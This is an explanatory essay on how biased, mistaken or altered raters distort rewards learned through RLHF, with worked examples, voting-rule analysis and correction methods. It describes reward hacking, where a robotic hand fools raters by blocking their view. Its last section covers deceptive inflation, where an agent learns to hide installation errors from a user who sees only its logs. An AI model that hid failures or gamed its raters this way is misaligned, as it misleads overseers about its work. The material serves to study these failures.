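# Whose values should a learned reward reflect when the person giving feedback is biased, mistaken or in an altered state?

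## How biases and passing states enter a learned reward

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mainly to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants. People compare the language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well on that prediction. This score is the learned reward, and it can reflect a judge's biases, factual mistakes and temporary state. The question of whose values the reward should reflect arises even with a single judge, because one person can judge the same two answers differently on different days.

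### Reward functions and the three stages of RLHF

A reward function assigns a number to each thing a system might do, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things out and shifts towards whatever brings more reward, so the reward function sets the goal of training. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the function down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. For such tasks, any simple formula based on a robot's sensor readings would capture only roughly what people want. They instead had people watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one, then fitted a reward function to those choices. About an hour of this feedback was enough to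 teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) carried the approach over to text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
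2. Reward modelling. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers each. The researchers split every ranking into pairs and fitted a reward model, a learned function that scores an answer by how much people are predicted to prefer it.
3. Policy training. "Policy" is the technical word for the system's rule for choosing outputs, here the language model itself. Reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of stage one.

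The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones people judged. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce odd outputs that score well but nobody would like.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model directly on the comparisons, and some developers do this instead of training a separate reward model. The method makes the same assumption about how people choose and aims at the same optimum as training with a reward model, so distorted comparisons affect it too.

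### The Bradley-Terry model and the rationality parameter

Stage two needs a bridge from choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise comparisons:

P(A over B) = logistic(beta × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With beta at 1, equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten points to both answers doesn't change them. The reward therefore measures how an answer compares with its rivals, not whether it is good.

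The rationality parameter, beta, measures how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. At zero she picks at random, and as beta grows, her chance of picking the worse option falls towards zero. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the formula from comparisons to other behaviour, such as demonstrating a task or switching a robot off. It derives the formula by assuming that a person settles for an option near the best. A person who accepts options further from the best has a lower beta.

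Comparisons alone cannot separate beta from the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving beta gives the same predictions. Developers usually fix beta at one value for everyone. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out that this convention treats every departure from the reward as the same kind of random noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person picks a worse option, the likelihood of her true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed beta rises. Setting beta too high, which assumes too much rationality, is therefore more dangerous than setting it too low, and simulations in the same paper support this.

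However, for every beta above zero, the modelled judge picks the better answer more than half the time, and lowering beta only moves that probability closer to 50%. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. This also moves the probability towards 50% without crossing it. The model can therefore describe a careless judge, but not one who reliably picks the worse answer. Fitting the model to that judge's ratings gives the worse answer the higher reward.

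### Three kinds of departure

People depart from the model in at least three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

Lasting biases skew a person's judgement in the same direction over time. One is anchoring, or giving too much weight to what one learned first. Horter and colleagues describe a physician who reads "asthma" on a chart and then discounts signs of heart failure. If she compared two draft diagnoses, she would tend to favour the one that repeats the chart. Another lasting bias is present bias, which economists model as hyperbolic discounting. People with this bias give immediate rewards disproportionate weight relative to later ones, and may rate a reply highly because it offers relief now. A person with a lasting bias can look very consistent, so the bias is easy to mistake for a preference.

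People giving feedback can also want the right thing but have false or missing beliefs about what happened. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a simulated robotic hand was grasping an object. The system learned to move the hand into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, and they could not tell the difference because they saw only flat images of the three-dimensional scene. A side view would have changed their ratings, even though they still wanted the hand to grasp the object.

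A person can also be wrong about her own reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone who chooses by her current estimate of that reward, which approaches the truth only with time. Beta is a separate quantity in that model, so someone with a high beta and a mistaken estimate will reliably choose wrongly.

Passing states such as drunkenness, exhaustion, anger, craving or mania (a period of abnormally raised mood and energy) change how a person judges the same two answers, and the change fades as the state does. Research on human feedback has begun to account for this. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, include a "human feedback state" in their formal framework, which can include the person's knowledge and exhaustion. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*,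 object that most models of the person giving feedback are static, although her energy and motivation change as she works. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a textbook chapter on RLHF, notes that her preferences may also shift over a long run of examples that RLHF treats as independent.

The practical effect of such shifts is largely unmeasured. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain at work may bias many paid raters in the same direction, but they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Exhaustion is the everyday case, while drunkenness, craving and mania are useful mostly as thought experiments because they can reverse a person's preferences so clearly.

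Biases, mistaken beliefs and passing states can overlap in the same person. Someone who has been drinking may also falsely believe that finding another job will take a week. It still helps to ask what would change her answer. If learning a fact would change it, the problem was a mistaken belief, and if a night's sleep would, it was a passing state. A lasting bias may remain even after she has slept and learned the facts.

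### Raters and users

Two sorts of people give feedback, and their judgements carry authority for different reasons.

A paid rater judges on someone else's behalf. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to infer what the writer of each prompt had wanted. The contractors followed written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but to save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that a contractor could misread what the user meant, and that the model reflects the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers rather than "human values" in general.

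When a rater is hired to follow instructions, the learned reward has no special reason to reflect her private tastes. If she is exhausted and starts to prefer short answers because they are quicker to read, she is doing the job badly, and discarding those ratings wrongs nobody, though they may be hard to spot. The distinction between her job and her private tastes is less clear when the task calls for a value judgement, because the instructions cannot settle everything and her own views decide the rest.

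A user who rates a reply is often the best witness to what she wanted, and if the reply concerns her own life, she also has some right to decide whether it is good. Discarding her rating because she was angry therefore needs a justification that discarding a tired contractor's does not. Her rating can still be inaccurate, however. Casper and colleagues warn that companies under cost pressure will gather feedback freely from users of their products, and that such data can be biased. One likely bias is a preference for answers that agree with one's own opinions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers the still unconfirmed conjecture that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt produce a more sycophantic, or flattering, reward than ratings from independent labelers.

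### Dana's ratings

To see how a passing state gets into the reward, suppose a user, Dana, has told an assistant that she is fed up with her job, and it offers her two replies. Reply A encourages her to resign tonight, and reply B suggests waiting. Over some months she compares this pair, or pairs very like it, many times, and her beta is 1 throughout.

When she is sober, her reward for A minus her reward for B is −1, so she picks A with probability logistic(−1), or 27%. After drinking, the difference is +2, and she picks A 88% of the time. No single reward difference fits both figures, even with a different beta for each evening, because they lie on opposite sides of 50%.

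A standard reward model takes in the prompt and the reply. Nothing in its input records whether Dana had been drinking, so it fits the mixture. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the mixture as an average over states, which for a finite list of states comes to:

pooled P(A over B) = sum over states s of share(s) × logistic(r_s(A) − r_s(B))

Here share(s) is the fraction of ratings that the person gives in state s, and r_s is her reward in that state. If 40% of Dana's ratings come after drinking, her pooled rate of picking A is 0.6 × 0.269 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.514. The reward difference that reproduces this rate is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.514/0.486), or about +0.05. The learned reward slightly favours telling her to resign tonight, although she gave most of her ratings when sober and leaned the other way in that state.

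The formula averages her chances of choosing A. Averaging the reward differences would give a larger value, +0.2, because the logistic curve flattens out, so a very strong preference adds little to a probability that is already high. The sign of the learned difference flips once she gives about 38% of the ratings while drinking.

More data of the same kind will not help, because they only make the estimate of the mixture more precise, and the mixture itself leans towards A. With a hundred ratings, the observed share of A is typically within about five points of 51.4%, so chance could easily put it on either side of half. With ten thousand, it is typically within half a point and almost always above half. If Dana's lapses were instead independent and had no direction on average, they would act as extra noise, and a larger sample would reduce their effect.

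Policy training then uses the fitted reward. The best possible policy for the objective in stage three has an exact formula. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp(reward/lambda), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambda is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. (Rafailov and colleagues call it beta, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) For two replies, training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(reward difference/lambda).

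Take lambda = 0.5 and a starting model that gives A and B equal odds.

| Ratings used for training | Dana picks A | Fitted difference | Odds of A multiplied by | Trained system gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober only | 27% | −1 | 0.14 | 12% |
| After drinking only | 88% | +2 | 55 | 98% |
| Pooled, 40% after drinking | 51.4% | +0.05 | 1.1 | 53% |

Pooling makes the odds of the resign-tonight reply about eight times as high as training on the sober ratings alone would. On a sober morning Dana gets reply A about half the time, though her sober ratings alone would have made it rare, and after drinking she gets reply B far more often than she would then choose. A weaker penalty makes the pooled system favour A more, giving it 63% of the time at lambda = 0.1. These figures are for the ideal optimum, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that in practice the change also depends on the model's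 capacity and the optimisation procedure.

### What Dana would say and what should count

Evidence can help answer the descriptive question of what Dana would say in another state. Developers could show her the same pair the next morning, or compare her late ratings with her early ones. But RLHF datasets seldom hold the records they would need. A typical dataset contains the prompt, the answers and the label, often with a timestamp, but hardly ever a direct measure of the rater's condition.

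Suppose that they succeed. Dana's messages have more typing errors after she drinks, say, and a reward model uses this cue to accurately predict −1 for some evenings and +2 for others. The developers still have to decide whether the assistant should encourage her to resign on the evenings when she would like it to. Better predictions can't settle this, because which of her answers ought to count is a normative question.

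In many cases the sober answer should take priority, but the choice is not always obvious. Two versions of Dana could give identical ratings. The first has three weeks' savings and forgets this when she drinks. The second has wanted to leave for two years and has the money to do so, but she stops being afraid only after a few glasses. Calling the drinking answer an error in the first case and candid in the second requires a normative assumption, a premise about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

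Researchers disagree even on whether people have true preferences that their ratings can fail to match. Horter and colleagues assume that they do, and that bias can hide them. Metz and colleagues allow that where judgements are subjective and inconsistent, a true reward function might not exist. The ordinary pooled method still settles conflicts between Dana's judgements, because it weights each of her states by how often she gives ratings in it. If she opened the assistant mainly on nights out, the drinking answer would count for more, whether or not anyone at the developer chose that rule deliberately.

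Five views offer a more deliberate rule. The first is to take the feedback as given and count each rating at face value, including the late ones, on the grounds that nobody is better placed than Dana to say what she prefers. The second is to infer the preferences behind her errors, using a model of how drink or bias distorts her choices. The third is to defer to reflection, meaning what Dana would judge if she were informed and calm and had time to think. The fourth is to give each state its own reward and require an explicit rule for deciding between them. This proposal has a formal version for rewards that change over time. The fifth is to set preference aside and consider what is good for Dana, whether she was fit to decide that evening, and what norms should bind an assistant that people turn to for advice.

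## Taking the feedback as given

The simplest way to treat Dana's ratings is to take every one at face value. Her expressed preferences then determine what the reward should be, and any rating that departs from the fitted pattern counts as noise. Most RLHF works this way by default, though few developers argue for it. The best arguments for it come from economics, where people have long disputed whether to respect consumers' choices or correct them.

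### Choices, mistakes and the power to correct them

A developer observes only what Dana chose. To call one of her ratings an error, he has to compare it with a preference she did not express and explain where that preference comes from. Behavioural economists such as Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler make a similar comparison when they judge a policy by what people would choose with full information, attention and self-control. The economist Robert Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, objects that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser inside an error-prone psychology. He argues that nobody has explained how this agent would reason. In his view, context affects even people's sense of what matters in life, so removing Dana's errors might not reveal a settled preference.

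Sugden allows that some corrections may be harmless, such as correcting the factual mistake of someone who picks the yellow box because she misremembers which fruit is in it. He is less willing to accept a correction from an experiment on compound interest, in which people valued the same investment differently depending on whether they read its final payout or its rate of return. For those who misunderstood compound interest, the experimenters treated the answer based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that both descriptions are accurate, and that someone untrained in finance probably doesn't reason in the separate steps that the correction assumes.

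His alternative is the opportunity criterion, which Sugden (2004) proposed in *The opportunity criterion* as a way to respect consumers without assuming that their preferences are coherent. Under this criterion, having more options is in a person's interest, whether or not her choices are consistent. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. A larger pension is better even if you don't know whether you will want to spend it on a cruise or on stray dogs, and a financial adviser can tell you so without judging what matters in your life.

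The criterion leaves people free to make their own mistakes and responsible for them. *Sugden's response to behavioural paternalism*, a review of Sugden's book by the think tank IREF, quotes his account of a responsible agent as someone who identifies with her own actions, past, present and future. If Dana thinks of herself this way, she would not blame her late ratings on somebody else.

Correcting feedback also gives the corrector power over the person who gave it. As a safeguard, Sugden requires that people acknowledge an error themselves before a policy corrects it for them. Most people would admit that they skip the small print when renewing insurance, so they could welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses prominent. Sunstein defends fuel-economy rules by arguing that car buyers neglect running costs, but Sugden asks whether the buyers believe this about themselves.

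Their approval afterwards is weak evidence. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes Sugden on Thomas, a patient who will be happy with whichever decision about an operation his doctor steers him towards. Thomas approves partly because he is still thinking in the doctor's terms. A developer who reinterprets Dana's ratings has similar influence, and Dana may never find out.

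These arguments count against careless correction, but they support training on feedback at face value less than they seem to. The opportunity criterion protects the options open to a person, but a trained assistant uses her past choices to decide what to offer her, which can narrow those options. Sugden also concedes that he says little in his book about people who recognise their own lapses of self-control, and Dana is one of these people if she regrets her late ratings.

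### When errors average out

The statistical argument is that a developer with enough ratings needn't identify the mistaken ones. Suppose each rating has a 60% chance of favouring the better answer, independently of the others. The majority of 11 ratings is then right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give conditions under which this works for a learned reward. They split the utility of an option, meaning how much a person values it when she judges it, into an average and an error. If the errors are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, the learned reward ranks the options by average utility. (They add a mild condition on the shape of the errors, which normal and uniform distributions meet.)

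The requirement of equal distributions matters because errors that average zero can still distort the ranking when they are larger for some options than for others. In a simulation by the same researchers, each option is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is either twice its number or zero, with equal chances, so its average utility still equals its number. Yet option 0.9 wins only 50% of its comparisons, because it is worth nothing half the time, while option 0.45 wins 55%. Standard preference learning therefore ranks 0.45 above 0.9.

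### Borda count and hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as Dana's drinking or the identity of each rater in a pooled dataset. They prove that, when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count. An option's Borda count here is its average chance of winning a comparison with another option.

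*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that reward learning ranks answers by Borda count, meaning by average win rate, when data is unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the answer's reward, so answers with higher win rates get higher rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, also follows Borda count.

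Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the students who rate it come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

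The table uses invented utilities for this example and the paper's illustrative split of 80% high-income and 20% low-income students. Each student always picks the reply she values more.

| Reply | Utility, high-income (80%) | Utility, low-income (20%) | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Essay tips | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Interview tips | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

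The grant reply has the highest average utility but the lowest Borda count. It wins only when a low-income student is choosing, and her choice counts once however much she needs the money. If she valued the reply at 4 instead of 20, its average utility would fall to 1.6, the lowest of the three, but every student would still make the same choices. A method that uses only the choices cannot distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

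This does not make average utility the right target because, as they point out, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, which critics say rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be partly why some language models sound like "the safe average". Some developers try to remove noise by taking a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by a majority.

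Real people waver, however, and *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that under the Bradley-Terry model, the less often someone wavers between two options, the stronger their preference. This information is harder to use once many people's choices are mixed together. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds that in a simplified setting, RLHF recovers a weighted average of people's utilities that gives less weight to people with strong preferences, because the logistic curve flattens out at large differences in utility.

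Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large the loss can be. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method achieves, and take the worst case. When utilities run from 0 to 1 and each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about half of beta, the rationality parameter. With beta at 10, any method may achieve only about a fifth of the best achievable average utility. The worst case gets worse as users choose more reliably, because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how strong their preferences are.

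Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit. It drops the single score and looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any rival policy. For large beta, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's, even without the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with beta. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility a typical chatbot loses. The comparison also relies on average utility across users, a standard that someone who takes feedback at face value may reject.

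### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an amendment called distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each answer a range of scores, for instance a normal distribution with a mean m and a standard deviation s. The predicted chance of preferring A to B becomes:

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has an S shape much like the logistic. A wide spread is a sign that something hidden may be affecting the ratings. It can remain however many ratings the developers collect, so it doesn't simply reflect a shortage of data.

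To test this, the researchers used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the pairs of answers by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained the reward model without telling it which standard applied to each pair, then measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained. The share was 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict between the two standards.

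They also tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. One version of the new method preferred it in 32% of cases when the researchers used its average scores, but in only 13% when they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%, slightly below the standard model's 68%. The improvement therefore came from choosing to be cautious about disputed answers, which goes beyond taking ratings as given.

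The developers might see from a wide spread that Dana's ratings of reply A conflict, but not that drink was the cause. To find the spread, they would need her comparisons with other replies, because the win rate between A and B can't determine both the gap between the means and the spread around them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when comparisons can reveal what a disagreement means, a question that comes before the choice of a rule for settling it.

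### KTO and human biases

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds a model of human bias into the training objective. It draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra dollar gained or lost matters less the further the outcome is from that point. Losses also matter more than equal gains, 2.25 times as much for the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments.

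KTO needs only a thumbs up or a thumbs down for each answer. Let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and let z be the reference point, an average of r over the model's own answers. The objective gives each answer a value:

- Thumbs up: u × logistic(k × (r − z))
- Thumbs down: d × logistic(k × (z − r))

Training raises the total value, so approved answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely. The number k sets how soon the curve flattens, while u and d set the weights given to approvals and rejections.

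Accommodating a bias would mean modelling it to infer what the person wants. KTO instead maximises value as the biased person perceives it, so in principle it adopts the bias. In practice it adopts little of it, because the default settings make u and d, the weights on undesirable and desirable outputs, equal, which removes the extra weight on losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues also acknowledge that a value function from money gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

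KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and the researchers suggest that such methods work partly because they reflect human biases. KTO's flattening curve certainly matters, since replacing it with a straight line cut one model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1. But the flattening also keeps extreme examples from affecting training. Many of those examples may be mislabelled, so this could help whether or not the curve resembles human psychology. Better test scores also don't show that the reward should reflect human biases.

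When ratings of the same two answers conflict, default KTO shifts the model towards the answer the majority prefers. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this clashes with many theories of fairness. Default KTO would also favour reply A for Dana, who picks A 51.4% of the time.

### The verdict on Dana

If the developers take Dana's ratings as given, A scores 0.05 higher than B, and the trained assistant encourages her to resign tonight 53% of the time. Someone who holds this view would say that the near-tie is accurate because she is divided about her job. They would add that her evenings are part of her life and that she may be more candid then. On this view, she can tell the developers to delete the late ratings if she rejects them, but until she does, the developers should not decide which ratings reflect the real Dana.

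That defence is weaker than it sounds, because the lead of 0.05 depends on which other replies she happens to rate. Suppose the developers add reply C, which encourages her to resign tonight and email her boss an insult. She likes C less than A, by three points when sober and by one after drinking, and she compares all three pairs equally often. She then picks A over C 86% of the time, but B over C only 70% of the time, because after drinking she prefers even C to being told to wait. The fitted lead of A over B grows to about 0.29 because of the developers' choice of replies, although she has not changed her mind about A or B.

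The averaging argument would fail if raters tended to err in the same direction, as they might if tiredness pushed many of them towards the same kind of answer. Suppose a common bias lowers each rating's chance of favouring the better answer from 60% to 45%. The majority of 11 ratings is then right about 37% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 16% of the time, so collecting more ratings makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

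## Inferring the preferences behind the errors

If most raters share a bias, more ratings won't remove it, but developers who know how the bias works may be able to correct for it. They can treat each rating as the result of both what a person wants and the mistakes she tends to make, and use a model of those mistakes to infer what she wants. On this view, Dana has an underlying preference about her job, and her sober and late ratings are both evidence of it.

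The view is most appealing when applied to people who reject their own behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that assumes this person's choices reflect their values could predict their next cigarette accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

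Researchers call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. A rational planner picks the option with the highest expected reward, while a biased one might give too much weight to immediate rewards. To infer a preference, developers assume a planner and look for the reward function that would make it behave as the person did. Even the standard method assumes a planner, one that is rational except for random noise.

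### Alice and the donut shop

In the main example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but turns off on the way and eats at a donut shop, even though another branch of the shop is closer to where she started. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she would have gone to the closer branch, and if she had preferred the café, she would have kept walking. A model that allows only for random noise can explain her route only as chance.

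Temptation is a better explanation. In the model, Alice plans with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. She is also "naive", meaning that when she plans her route, she doesn't foresee that the donut will tempt her more once it is close.

Her route can reveal her preference. Suppose, for example, that k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and the café is worth V. The closer branch is 4 steps from the start, the branch where she ends up is 5 steps away, and the café is 7 steps away.

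- At the start, the closest donut is worth 10/5 = 2 to her and the café is worth V/8. She heads for the café only if V is above 16.
- One step from the second branch, the donut there is worth 10/2 = 5. The café is still 3 steps away and worth V/4. She gives in only if V is below 20.

Her route therefore implies that the café is worth between 16 and 20 to her, which is more than the donut she actually ate.

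An observer wouldn't know k in advance, or whether Alice knew which places were open. Evans and colleagues infer all of this together, using Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

Here "person" stands for one combination of utilities, beliefs, discounting strength, noise level and type of planner. The researchers start with every combination equally likely, then score each one by how probable it makes the observed route. The result is a probability distribution over combinations, so it can show how one conclusion depends on another. For example, a higher value for the café fits Alice's route only if her discounting is stronger too.

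Beth's beliefs matter when inferring why she takes a long route to the café. She may be "sophisticated", meaning that she foresees that the donut shop would tempt her and avoids it. But if her route also leads towards a noodle shop that happens to be closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. An observer can't tell from a single walk which explanation is right.

The researchers then considered someone who ate donuts on two walks and took Beth's long route to the café on a third. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A model without discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise, which also made its predictions of the person's next choice uncertain. Modelling the error can therefore improve predictions as well as change the inferred preference.

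To check whether such inferences are reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same three walks, and 54% said that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is compatible with an even split, though it suggests that people don't simply count visits. In another experiment, people explained a single walk without knowing the walker's past choices or knowledge. They found false beliefs, or a simple liking for one branch over the other, more plausible than temptation, which matched the model's inferences.

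Agreement with human observers shows that people make this inference naturally, but they could all be wrong about Alice. The researchers call for a better standard. They also treat her undiscounted utilities as her real preferences, which is a normative assumption. Someone could reply that Alice prefers her pleasures sooner and made no mistake, and a proof shows that behaviour alone cannot settle such disputes.

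### How a known bias can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's preferences can often be easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, provided the observer knows exactly how the irrational person errs.

Random noise is the simplest example of an error that reveals preferences. How often a noisy chooser picks the worse option shows how strongly she prefers the better one. A perfectly rational person's choices can't show this, because she always picks the better option. Chan and colleagues compare the two using mutual information, the amount by which knowing someone's behaviour reduces uncertainty about her reward. They prove that for some choice problems, rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while a noisy chooser's behaviour identifies it completely.

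A systematic bias can have the same effect. In one driving simulation, a driver could have any of four reward functions, and an observer could not tell in advance which. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic similarly under all four, so watching her taught the observer almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. Her short-sightedness made her behaviour depend more on what she wanted, so watching her reduced the observer's uncertainty by about as much as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

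Chan and colleagues also simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism and short-sightedness, in small random environments. Given enough data, every kind except the one based on prospect theory had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour.

These gains depend on a correct model of the bias. Treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than not learning from her at all. In many of the simulations, a learner given the kind of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed noise. But learning more from a biased person than from a rational one required a precise model.

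The researchers used simulated people because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. Asking people what they want, or inferring it from what they do, requires an assumption about their biases, which is what the experiment is supposed to test. The evidence therefore shows that the method works if people have underlying rewards and the assumed planner is right, but it can't show that these conditions hold for Dana.

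If they did hold, her late ratings might be especially useful. Suppose that when she is sober, fear of change makes her choose to wait however much she dislikes her job. Her sober ratings would then contain no information about how much she dislikes it. If drink removes the fear and changes nothing else, her late ratings would contain that information, and developers who knew this would want to keep them. If drink instead makes her reckless about everything, developers could learn little from those ratings about how much she dislikes her job.

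### Correcting for false beliefs

It is easier to defend a correction when the person was wrong about a fact. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study people who see only part of what an AI system did. They keep the logistic formula from the Bradley-Terry model but replace the reward of each outcome with the reward that the person expects, given what she saw:

P(log 1 over log 2) = logistic(beta × (E₁ − E₂))

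Each E is an average over the outcomes that could lie behind a log, weighted by how likely she thinks they are.

In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the user sees only a log of its work. The agent can hide error messages. When the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the user thinks the agent either never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that not trying is worth 0 to her, a failure with a visible error −5 and a hidden failure −6. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, a log that omits the program is worth 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2 to her. She therefore prefers it to a log that shows the error, and standard RLHF trains the agent to hide its failures, though she likes hidden failures least. Training stops rewarding the agent for hiding errors only when she thinks the probability of a hidden failure is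 above 5/6, or about 83%.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent's work looks better than it is. Too much suspicion causes a different problem, overjustification. If the user doubts that a silent log means success, the agent learns to fill the log with details she would rather not read. The researchers prove that when the log follows deterministically from what happened, and the policy RLHF favours differs from the truly best one, RLHF produces at least one of these problems.

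Developers who knew what the user believed could correct for it by fitting rewards to the outcomes rather than to the logs. They would then read the −1.2 as a mixture:

−1.2 = 0.2 × r(hidden failure) + 0.8 × r(not trying)

If other comparisons show that not trying is worth 0, the hidden failure must be worth −1.2/0.2 = −6, and the agent no longer gains by hiding it.

However, the other comparisons may not exist. In the researchers' version of the example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The ratings so obtained reflect only an average over the two cases, and a reward function that rewards hiding errors can fit them as well as the true one. More generally, no amount of feedback can rule out a change to the reward function that cancels out in the user's expectations.

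Lang and colleagues ran four tests with a simulated user whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the four. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the ratings had not ruled out the wrong reward functions. They also prove that when the ratings determine the reward, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

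With real people, the main difficulty is finding out what they believe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop a general theory of how to use models of people's beliefs to interpret their feedback. They introduce a looser requirement, called belief model covering, that avoids the need for an exact model. They also make a preliminary proposal to use the internal representations of foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) also concerns the beliefs behind ratings. Beliefs can also change during the process. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives guarantees for inferring the reward of someone who is still learning to act well, but proves that in some settings none is possible.

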